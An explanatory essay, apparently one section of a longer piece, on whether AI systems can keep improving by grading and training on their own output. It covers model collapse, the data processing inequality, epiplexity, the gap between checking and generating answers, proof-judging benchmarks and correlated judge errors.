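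One possible limit on recursive AI improvement is the supply of tests. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that building training tasks and environments has become a $10 billion industry. A supplier might hire a specialist in cross-border company buyouts to prepare realistic files, a task and criteria for success, and AI companies buy such packages by the thousand. Reed cites one supplier's account in which an engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. If every new skill takes a week of expert work, progress will depend on how many experts the industry can hire. However, AI agents are now speeding up this work, which would loosen the constraint.

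Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Automatic rewards have made models much better at coding, but building a better successor also takes abilities that such rewards don't train. Using many agents doesn't necessarily help, because copies of one model share its training and tend to converge on the same tasks. Salvaggio compares the result to microphone feedback. He also cites an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded their work. The agents could set up experiments but kept going when an approach was plainly failing. This is a serious weakness in the models tested, but the experiment doesn't rule out correcting it with better training.

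Chen and colleagues identify a limit that a better judge might not remove. A system may not notice when a question is no longer worth pursuing. A better judge would help decide whether a proposed line of research is sound, because that is a form of verification. But the judge scores work on a question that has already been chosen, so a training loop could have an accurate judge, varied tasks and steady gains and still be working on the wrong problem.

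Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, makes a more practical case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up AI research and expects large gains, but thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert also estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training.

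Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher may gain a lot from directing three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

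If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, 100 agents make it about 9.2 times faster, and 10,000 agents still make it less than 10 times faster. According to Lambert, the parts that are hard to divide are the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments. Reliable self-grading might replace some of that intuition, but it wouldn't shorten a three-week training run.

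Past growth may be a poor guide to how much the difficulty of working in parallel will limit AI research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional way to predict an intelligence explosion is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Automation could make those inputs grow far faster, and the difficulty of working in parallel might then matter much more. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats software progress as the product of two inputs, research labor and computing power for experiments. In its model, AI multiplies the labor while the computing power stays fixed, so each researcher has a smaller share of it as more are added.

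The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the whole loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If its strength corresponds to r in the earlier formula, the size of each round's gain relative to the last, then r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the later rounds together would add only 11% to 25% to the first gain. Naam still expects very fast progress and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The estimate also describes the loop as it is today, whereas the case for self-grading is that a reliable judge would make it stronger.

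### What each view predicts

Rapid progress in math and coding fits all three views, because those fields combine quick checks with plentiful tasks and cheap experiments. Their predictions differ when only one of these factors is missing or changes.

| What to look at | If self-grading is enough | If outside checks set the limit | If other inputs set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed loop that runs for many rounds | Gains continue once the judge is good enough | Gains stop or reverse as the model reinforces its own errors | Gains depend mainly on the computing power spent on each round |
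| A better judge, with the same computing power | Progress speeds up and stays faster | Progress speeds up only where the judge agrees with outside results | Little changes |
| More computing power and experiments, with the same judge | Gains soon level off | Gains continue only on checkable tasks | Gains continue on most tasks |
| Tasks without a quick outside check | Ability rises with the model's own judgment | Ability lags until someone builds a check or real results arrive | Ability lags where data, experts or experiments are scarce |
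| Tasks that the model writes for itself | They stay varied and useful | They help only where an outside check can confirm the answers | They become repetitive unless people redirect the model |
| AI research that AI increasingly carries out | Each generation brings gains at least as large as the last | Benchmark scores rise faster than usefulness | Experiments and human decisions take up a growing share of the time |

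## Whether a closed loop can add anything new

The forum commenter who doubted Branwen's loop argued that a model can't improve itself past what it already knows. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, seems to prove this. If it does, no closed loop can sustain improvement, however well the model grades itself.

### The data processing inequality

Information is measured in bits. Suppose a coin lies under one of 1,024 cups, all equally likely. Finding it takes 10 bits, because you can locate it with ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. A note that narrows the search to 64 cups provides 4 bits about the coin's position. The mutual information between two things, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits you learn about one by observing the other.

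Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that a model learned from, and Y anything the model writes using only that data and random numbers. Then, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the inequality,

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Someone who knows only what the note says about the coin can rewrite it a thousand times, but all the versions together will still carry at most 4 bits about where the coin is. Likewise, neither samples from a language model nor a successor trained only on those samples can hold more information about the world than the model does.

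If nobody filters the samples, the successor doesn't even differ from the original in the ideal case. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, derive this from the loss that training minimizes. If Q is the current model and R its successor, the successor's average loss on Q's output is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q's output, which training the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities are from Q's and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q. If Q gets a question right one time in four, the copy will too.

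### Model collapse

Real training sets are finite, so they miss things. A sample of 100 answers will leave out an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 90% of the time. A successor that copies the sample's frequencies will never give that answer, and nor will any model after it. Zenil and colleagues measure the loss of variety by the chance that two random answers differ. On average, each round multiplies that chance by

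1 − 1/N

where N is the number of samples. With 100 samples per round, 37% of the original variety remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Eventually a single answer survives for each question, and its chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. A model that was right one time in four on every question would end up always right on about a quarter of them and always wrong on the rest. It would have lost its variety without gaining any accuracy.

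Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this kind of degeneration "model collapse". They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the same passages, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training later models only on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a remark about translation into more than 100 languages.

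The model was tiny by current standards, and the researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations, which narrows the output even before retraining. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

Later work confirmed the importance of keeping real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two procedures in linear models, which fit data with a weighted sum. If each round's synthetic data replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the synthetic data is added to everything collected so far, the error stays below a fixed limit. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to nothing. The two results are compatible because the papers define collapse differently. In the first paper,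 collapse is error that grows without limit, while in the second it is higher error than the same amount of purely real data would give. Adding synthetic data can therefore keep the error bounded and still be worse than adding real data.

The share of real data doesn't have to stay above any fixed level, as *Position* (2025) also stresses. Zenil and colleagues give an example in which each round mixes a share of the true distribution into the model's own. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Both sequences of shares fall to zero, but only the first has an infinite sum.

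A filter can also prevent collapse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the images degraded badly. When a second network kept only the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit, the generator's output became sharper. The filtered generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.56 for one trained on 60,000 real digits.

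The network doing the filtering had itself learned from 60,000 real images, so its filtering added information that the generator lacked. When Yi and colleagues trained the filtering network on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. They also proved, for linear models, that repeated filtering draws the model toward the verifier's own estimate of the truth. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model improves at first, because filtering removes the model's random errors, and then levels off or gets worse as it absorbs the verifier's mistakes.

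### Sharpening

In a closed loop, the model has to be its own filter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how this can help without violating the inequality. They call the process sharpening, which means moving probability toward answers that the model already rates highly. For each question x, a fully sharpened model gives the answer y with the highest value of

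r(y | x)

where r is a score computed from the original model alone. In the simplest version, r is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

A model doesn't always give its most probable answer. Suppose it begins with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. After "yes" it has three equally likely ways to continue, and after "no" only one. The most probable complete answer starts with "no" and has a probability of 40%, while each of the others has 20%. A model that picks the likeliest word at every step will start with "yes" and miss it. With long answers, finding the most probable one can be intractable, even though it is easy to compute the probability of any given answer. Huang and colleagues therefore describe these hard-to-find answers as a form of hidden knowledge.

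The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, kept the one the model considered most probable, and fine-tuned the model on the results. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, became 19% more accurate on a set of difficult math problems, relative to picking the most likely token at each step, but only 2% more accurate on grade-school math. These figures somewhat overstate the method's typical benefit, because the researchers chose combinations of models and tasks that had looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

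In other tests, choosing among more samples made the results worse. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, the score favored answers that were too short to include the reasoning the problem required. Short answers tend to be more probable because their probability is the product of fewer terms.

Sharpening also depends on what the model can already produce. Huang and colleagues prove that, for methods that learn by sampling, the number of samples needed grows with the average of one divided by the top-rated answer's probability. If that answer turns up once in a million tries, the model needs about a million tries to find it. They show that more deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement, though their clearest example is a highly simplified model.

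Even when sharpening works, further rounds change nothing once the model always gives its top-rated answer. Where that answer is wrong, the model is now wrong every time. Majority-vote rewards carry a similar risk. Researchers disagree about whether training against outside checks does much more than sharpen.

### What selection and computation add

Branwen's reply to the inequality, in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, starts with selection. If a person picks one sample out of 1,024, the choice adds at most 10 bits, for the same reason that finding the coin took 10. A million such choices would add at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. A right-or-wrong verdict adds less. It carries at most 0.81 bits if the model gets the question right a quarter of the time, and none if the model always gets it right. This also shows why a model learns nothing from a group of 16 answers that all get the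 same mark.

However, the extra information comes from whatever makes the choice. If the model picks its own favorite, the choice depends only on what the model already contains and on chance, so the inequality applies to the chosen sample as it did to the others. Selection therefore explains how a loop with an outside check can learn new things, but it doesn't let a closed loop do so.

A closed loop can add something new through computation. A language model trained on a chess program's games gains the results of a search it couldn't have carried out itself, even though the games contain no information beyond the rules. Branwen concludes that the data processing inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because it describes an ideal learner that draws every possible conclusion from its data, and no such learner exists.

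Zenil and colleagues, who are much more skeptical of self-training, agree on this point and calculate a simple case. Suppose the 1,024 cups are made of glass, so the coin is in plain view, but an observer has time to look at only some of them. After looking at b cups out of n, the observer has gained on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits. Looking at half of the cups gives 5.5 bits and looking at all of them gives 10. The scene contained all 10 bits from the start, and more looking can't reveal an eleventh. The inequality sets the ceiling, but a learner with limited time may be far below it and have a great deal of room to improve.

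### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much such a learner can get out of a set of data. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Imagine sending the data X to someone in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and then the details that the program fails to predict. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. The best one minimizes

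|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average cost of the details. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, S_T(X). It represents the structure that a learner with that much time can find. The remaining cost, H_T(X), is whatever still looks random.

A string of alternating zeros and ones has low epiplexity and little remaining unpredictability, since a very short program predicts it perfectly. Coin flips also have low epiplexity, but their remaining unpredictability is high because no program helps predict them. Data has high epiplexity when a long program predicts it much better than a short one. Researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a network and adding up how far its loss on each new batch exceeds the finished network's loss on the same batch. A long, steady decline in the loss indicates that the network is learning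 a lot of structure.

AlphaZero shows why the time limit matters. Its algorithm and the rules of chess fit in a small program. By traditional measures, the trained network contains hardly any more information than that program, because anyone with unlimited time could run the program and get the network. But running it takes thousands of hours on specialized chips. A player with limited time therefore gains much more from the network, which holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, than from the rules alone.

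The extreme case is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is thought to be an example. If a one-way function gives each input X its own output Y, an observer with unlimited time can work out X from Y with certainty. Assuming such functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that a learner with realistic limits finds it harder to predict X from Y than Y from X. The difference, in bits, grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

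A training loop can use this difference. A model can multiply two primes and set the product as a factoring problem, which comes with a correct answer even if the model would be unable to solve it. But a completely one-way problem would be useless as practice, because the solver could find no pattern to learn. Finzi and colleagues also prove that a good pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long output that looks almost entirely random and has almost no epiplexity, so computation can produce endless new-looking data from which a model would learn almost nothing.

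They demonstrated the difference by training language models on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns, the models learned everything quickly. With rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, they learned nothing. With rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving as they trained. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

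### Learnable information in a self-play loop

A loop can sustain itself only if the tasks it generates keep supplying structure of this kind. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, tested this by measuring epiplexity in a coding loop modeled on Absolute Zero, in which a model writes three kinds of programming task for itself. In deduction, the solver gets a program and an input and predicts the output. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that produces that output. In induction, it gets inputs and outputs and writes the program.

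The researchers had three Qwen models write tasks, then trained solvers of different sizes on them. Stronger models wrote tasks with more learnable information. The strongest was a newer model with 4 billion parameters, which beat older ones with 7 and 14 billion. Induction tasks contained far more learnable information than the other two kinds. As the solver got larger, the amount of information it could extract rose and then fell.

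Liu and colleagues think the larger solvers had begun to memorize the tasks. But a fall in epiplexity can also be a good sign. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity dropped sharply once a model had enough computing power, probably because it had learned the simple rule behind the patterns and no longer needed a long list of shortcuts. Researchers can't tell memorizing from understanding by epiplexity alone, so they also have to look at scores on new tasks.

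Liu and colleagues then ran the loop for several rounds. Learnable information fluctuated wildly instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer fell back on a few patterns. Absolute Zero grades answers by running code, so grading errors are an unlikely explanation. Reliable grading was apparently not enough to keep the tasks useful.

Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting improvement. The proposer and judge have to improve along with the solver, so that tasks stay just beyond what the solver can do. The model's capacity has to grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, or it won't be able to learn from the new tasks. The system also has to look for outside information, such as documents that bear on its current mistakes. The experiments were small, and none used a loop that met all three conditions, so the conditions remain a proposal.

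Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) used epiplexity as a reward in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a generator, with no outside verifier, to write text that would increase the epiplexity of a second model's training data. The second model's scores on a standard set of language tests improved. They also trained separate models on five collections of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, and found that higher epiplexity correlated with better scores on other tasks (a correlation of 0.88). Five collections are a small sample, but the result suggests that a loop could choose useful practice material without anyone labeling it.

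### New conclusions and new facts

The objection is therefore wrong in its broad form. A model can improve by training on its own output because its initial training captures far less than its data implies. The narrower objection is correct that a closed loop can't make new observations and can only work out more of what follows from the rules and facts it already has. With enough computation, a model that can do arithmetic can determine whether any given 50-digit number is prime, but no amount of computation will show how a new drug affects the liver if the answer doesn't follow from the model's data.

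Zenil and colleagues point out that self-play in chess isn't closed in this sense, because the rules determine the result of every game. Outside input therefore doesn't have to come from people, and their example of shrinking shares suggests that it can become a tiny part of the training data. Tom Reed's isolated data center would still need some outside input to learn about customers or diseases, but perhaps not much.

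In mathematics and much of programming, nearly everything worth knowing follows from known rules, so the inequality leaves a closed loop a great deal of room to improve. But the model has to apply the rules itself, and unlike a proof checker, it may accept an invalid step. It will then train on the false conclusion and may build on it in the next round. How much a closed loop can improve in these fields depends on how reliably the model catches its own mistakes.

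## Whether models check answers better than they produce them

A model can learn from its own judgments only if it rates its better answers more highly. A language model may struggle to check an answer that a computer program can check easily, and it may repeat the mistakes it made when answering. People often overlook these problems because checking seems easier than solving, as it is with a Sudoku. Researchers have therefore measured how much a model gains from judging its own answers.

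### Defining the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generator–verifier gap an exact definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f gives. A model g, which may be the same one, scores each answer, and the scores become weights. Answers with higher scores count for more, and a weight of zero removes an answer altogether. If f[g] stands for the answers after this reweighting, then

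gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10. A model answers five times and gets $10 three times, for an accuracy of 60%. One wrong answer treats 50 minutes as half an hour and gets $6. The other makes the same mistake but adds an invented $2 bonus and gets $8. The verifier accepts two of the right answers and the $8 answer, so two of its five verdicts are wrong. Even so, two of the three accepted answers are right, or 66.7%, and the gap between their accuracy and that of all five answers is 6.7 percentage points.

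A short calculation shows when a verifier helps. Suppose a share p of the answers to a question is right, and the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is higher than p whenever a is larger than b. In the babysitting example, a is 2/3 and b is 1/2. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones adds nothing, because a and b are equal.

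The gap also depends on how much room there is to improve. A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance from a perfect score and averages the results. In the example, the relative gap is 6.7 out of a possible 40 points, or about 17%.

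Training has to turn the better selection of answers into a better model. If ε is the update error, meaning how far the new model's average quality can differ from that of the reweighted answers, then

J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

If the new model reproduces the selected answers perfectly, it improves by the whole gap in quality between those answers and the old model's usual ones. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a round of self-training could improve a model before they do any training. Test scores after training are less reliable. In one experiment, two models gained more in their first round than the gap could explain, because they had also learned to write answers in the format the test required.

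### The first measurements

Song and colleagues measured the gap in 21 models from families such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, the newest from 2024. They used base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and graded each answer once. One grading method used the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned about the answer and then scored it from 1 to 10.

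The researchers concluded that the smallest models can't improve themselves. Across eight grading settings, a Qwen-1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters gained at most 0.4 points and lost as much as 3.7. But a Qwen-2 model of the same size gained 4.6 points under its best setting and lost 6.6 under its worst. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reported a threshold below which models often turned right answers into wrong ones when revising their own work.

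Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial training on text. When Qwen-2 models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap was 1.6% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 10.0% for 1.5 billion, 13.7% for 7 billion and 14.3% for 72 billion. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The largest of these models was already right 82% of the time, so its relative gap of 14.3% was an absolute gap of only 2.1 percentage points. Models further trained as assistants often didn't follow the pattern. Song and colleagues suggest that this further training may already have included some self-improvement.

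The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised that by 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. They couldn't reliably check a 4×4 grid, although a program can do so in a few lines of code. Jason Wei's rule that AI will master whatever is easy to verify is therefore safer when a program does the verifying than when the model does. On trivia questions, filtering gained close to nothing at every model size, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't confirm it either.

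Models also checked one another's work. The table gives the gap in percentage points when Qwen-2 models of different sizes answered GSM8K problems and checked the answers. Each answer's score was the probability that the checking model assigned to "Correct".

| Model that answers | Checked by 0.5B | Checked by 1.5B | Checked by 7B | Checked by 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
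| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The largest model added 24.9 points to the smallest model's score but only 2.4 to its own. Its own score had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because the model closed about a third of the smallest model's distance from a perfect score and only 13% of its own. As the bottom row shows, the two smallest models made the largest one worse when they judged its answers.

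### Why the gap closes

A self-improvement loop can last only if the model checks answers better than it produces them in every round. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had approved, this gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. With the simpler grading method, the 7-billion-parameter model reached that point after one round.

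The model's answers also became less varied, as measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With each round, the 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to be right on its first try, but it solved fewer problems than before when given many tries, up to 128. It had stopped producing some rare correct answers, probably because it had failed to grade them as correct.

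To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with the true answers, and the loss of variety disappeared. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, the loss returned. On some questions, the larger model kept approving the same wrong answer, and the smaller model converged on that answer. The damage therefore came from grading errors, not from repeated training itself.

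Suppose the gap on a fixed set of problems starts at 10 points and halves every round. Even if training captures the whole gap each time, the earlier formula for the total gain, with r at 0.5, limits the model to 20 points, and it gains 17.5 of them in the first three rounds. The gaps that Song and colleagues measured closed faster than that.

Something therefore has to renew the gap. The model could move on to harder problems, where it again gets some answers right and some wrong, as long as it can still tell which are right. The judge could also improve between rounds, or new information could come from outside.

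### Better solvers make subtler mistakes

As a model gets better at solving problems, its wrong answers become harder to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions in math, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and had each model check every model's answers, including its own. On math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one.

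The difference has a large effect on the gap. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts all of its right answers. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 82% of the answers it accepts are right, which is a gap of 22 points. If the same judge rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, 64% of those it accepts are right, and the gap is 4 points.

Weaker models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A stronger model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues also found that judges tend to check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. When judges rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39% of the time. A judge that works this way has to do the same work as a solver, and its verdicts are unreliable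 on the same problems it can't solve.

A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard math problems, accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones leveled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the solver was strong, OpenAI's GPT-4o was little better as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither helped much.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine tests and found that models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when the checking model came from a different family. Song and colleagues had found a relative gap between checking and producing answers that grew with computation, but in newer models with extensive reasoning training, such as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 family, the gain from self-checking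 was minimal.

Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Searching for phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. But if this explanation is right, training has made checking part of how the models answer, as it should if the self-improvement argument is correct. The models would then already have the gain that another round of checking would have brought.

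Reasoning training made Qwen3 models 35 points more accurate at solving problems. It also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even as they got better at checking answers from other model families. Their skill at checking evidently helped least with answers like their own. Across pairs of models, the more the judge's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted.

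### Judging mathematical proofs in 2026

Most of these experiments tested only whether a final answer was right. A proof is a stricter test, because one bad step can invalidate it even when the conclusion is true. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had leading models write proofs for university-level problems and judge 888 proofs that experts had marked in detail. The table shows the share of doctoral qualifying-exam problems that each model proved, and how it judged other proofs.

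| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were equally good at proving these theorems, but Opus accepted most of the flawed proofs and DeepSeek caught most of them. If half the proofs in a collection were valid, filtering with Opus would raise the valid share to 61%, while filtering with GPT-5.5 would raise it to 75%.

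Some of the correct rejections were also partly luck. When Kong and colleagues required a judge to identify the real error, GPT-5.5's success on flawed proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. A loop that needs only an accept or reject verdict could still use such judgments, but a solver that tried to learn from the explanations would often be misled.

The researchers deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, so these models would probably do better on typical ones. The proofs also came from various models, so the results don't directly measure how well a model grades its own proofs. Even so, they show that a model can excel at advanced mathematics and still accept most of the bad proofs it is given.

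Models can sometimes check answers well but fail to do so because of how they are instructed. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on proofs of olympiad problems. They averaged each model's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini, a small difference for models so far apart in size, although the open models were less consistent when they judged the same proof again. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27%, because it began rejecting valid proofs.

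When the judges accepted a flawed proof, they had often either repeated its bad step as if it were sound or filled in a missing argument and credited the proof with it. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for instructions that would prevent this. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of 12 prompts led one open model to find the error, while with the strictest single prompt it found only 108. One of the 12 was an instruction to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial, which made use of the model's habit of filling in gaps.

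These prompts also rejected many valid proofs, so the researchers searched again for a combination that balanced the two kinds of error. The resulting method collects 12 verdicts and accepts a proof if at least eight are favorable. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the leading models. Better use of a model can therefore widen the gap between its ability to check answers and its ability to produce them, without new training. But the agent needed proofs that people had already graded to find out which prompts worked, so this improvement relied on outside checks.

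Kong and colleagues also relied on them to build a specialized judge. They started with a 35-billion-parameter model that had rejected only 39% of flawed proofs, and trained it on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs and about 1,200 repaired ones. The finished system reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if every reading is favorable. It judged new proofs considerably better than GPT-5.5 did, although GPT-5.5 is far better at mathematics than the model the judge was built from.

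Having a model check a proof several times helps when its errors vary from one reading to the next. If each reading had an independent 50% chance of catching a flaw, all eight readings would miss it only once in 256 times. But if each reading also had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, and one rejection were enough, eight readings would reject a valid proof 34% of the time. And if the model is prone to missing a particular mistake, all eight readings may miss it.

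### A model's view of its own work

Models can overlook an error in their own writing that they would catch in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical mistakes either into a user's message or into the opening of the model's own reply, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. In a simple case, the inserted text claimed that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

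1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of users' errors but only 20% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in its correction rate. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to correct these mistakes, since they did so when a user appeared to have made them.

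The blind spot seems to come from the training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no change-of-mind words such as "wait" or "hold on", whereas text from reasoning models contains many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many with corrections, reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

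The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, so it isn't an estimate of how often models miss their real mistakes. When the models' own uncorrected errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to catch the rest in any setting. A training loop also usually gives the judge the answer as new text to assess, much as a user would. The blind spot is therefore probably a minor obstacle to self-grading, and developers know how to reduce it.

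Models' preference for their own style may be harder to remove. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answers more favorably than outside judges did. Removing the detailed marking criteria didn't weaken the effect. The models favored their own answers even when the names were hidden, and showing the names slightly reduced the bias.

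Other results are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge text about images, found some self-preference in every model it tested, but much more in Gemini 2.5 Pro than in GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of self-preference among its three judges. Self-preference is also difficult to measure, since a model may rank its own answers highly because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies that tried to separate bias from real differences in quality using tasks with known answers.

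Self-preference doesn't always matter to a closed loop. If a model gives all its own answers the same undeserved bonus, their ranking doesn't change, and a training method such as GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's average score. The bonus would do harm if the loop kept every answer above a fixed score, or if the bonus were larger for some answers than for others. There are signs that it does vary, since research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* links self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that judges favor text they find predictable. A loop with that bias would reward the model's most typical answers, including its most typical mistakes, and pass over a rare answer that happened to be right.

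### Errors that judges share

An obvious remedy is to bring in other models as judges. Lu and colleagues found that a judge from another family did help, but a panel of judges is less informative than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n judges with correlation ρ are worth:

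n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, the formula gives about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system appeared significantly better until the researchers accounted for the judges' shared errors.

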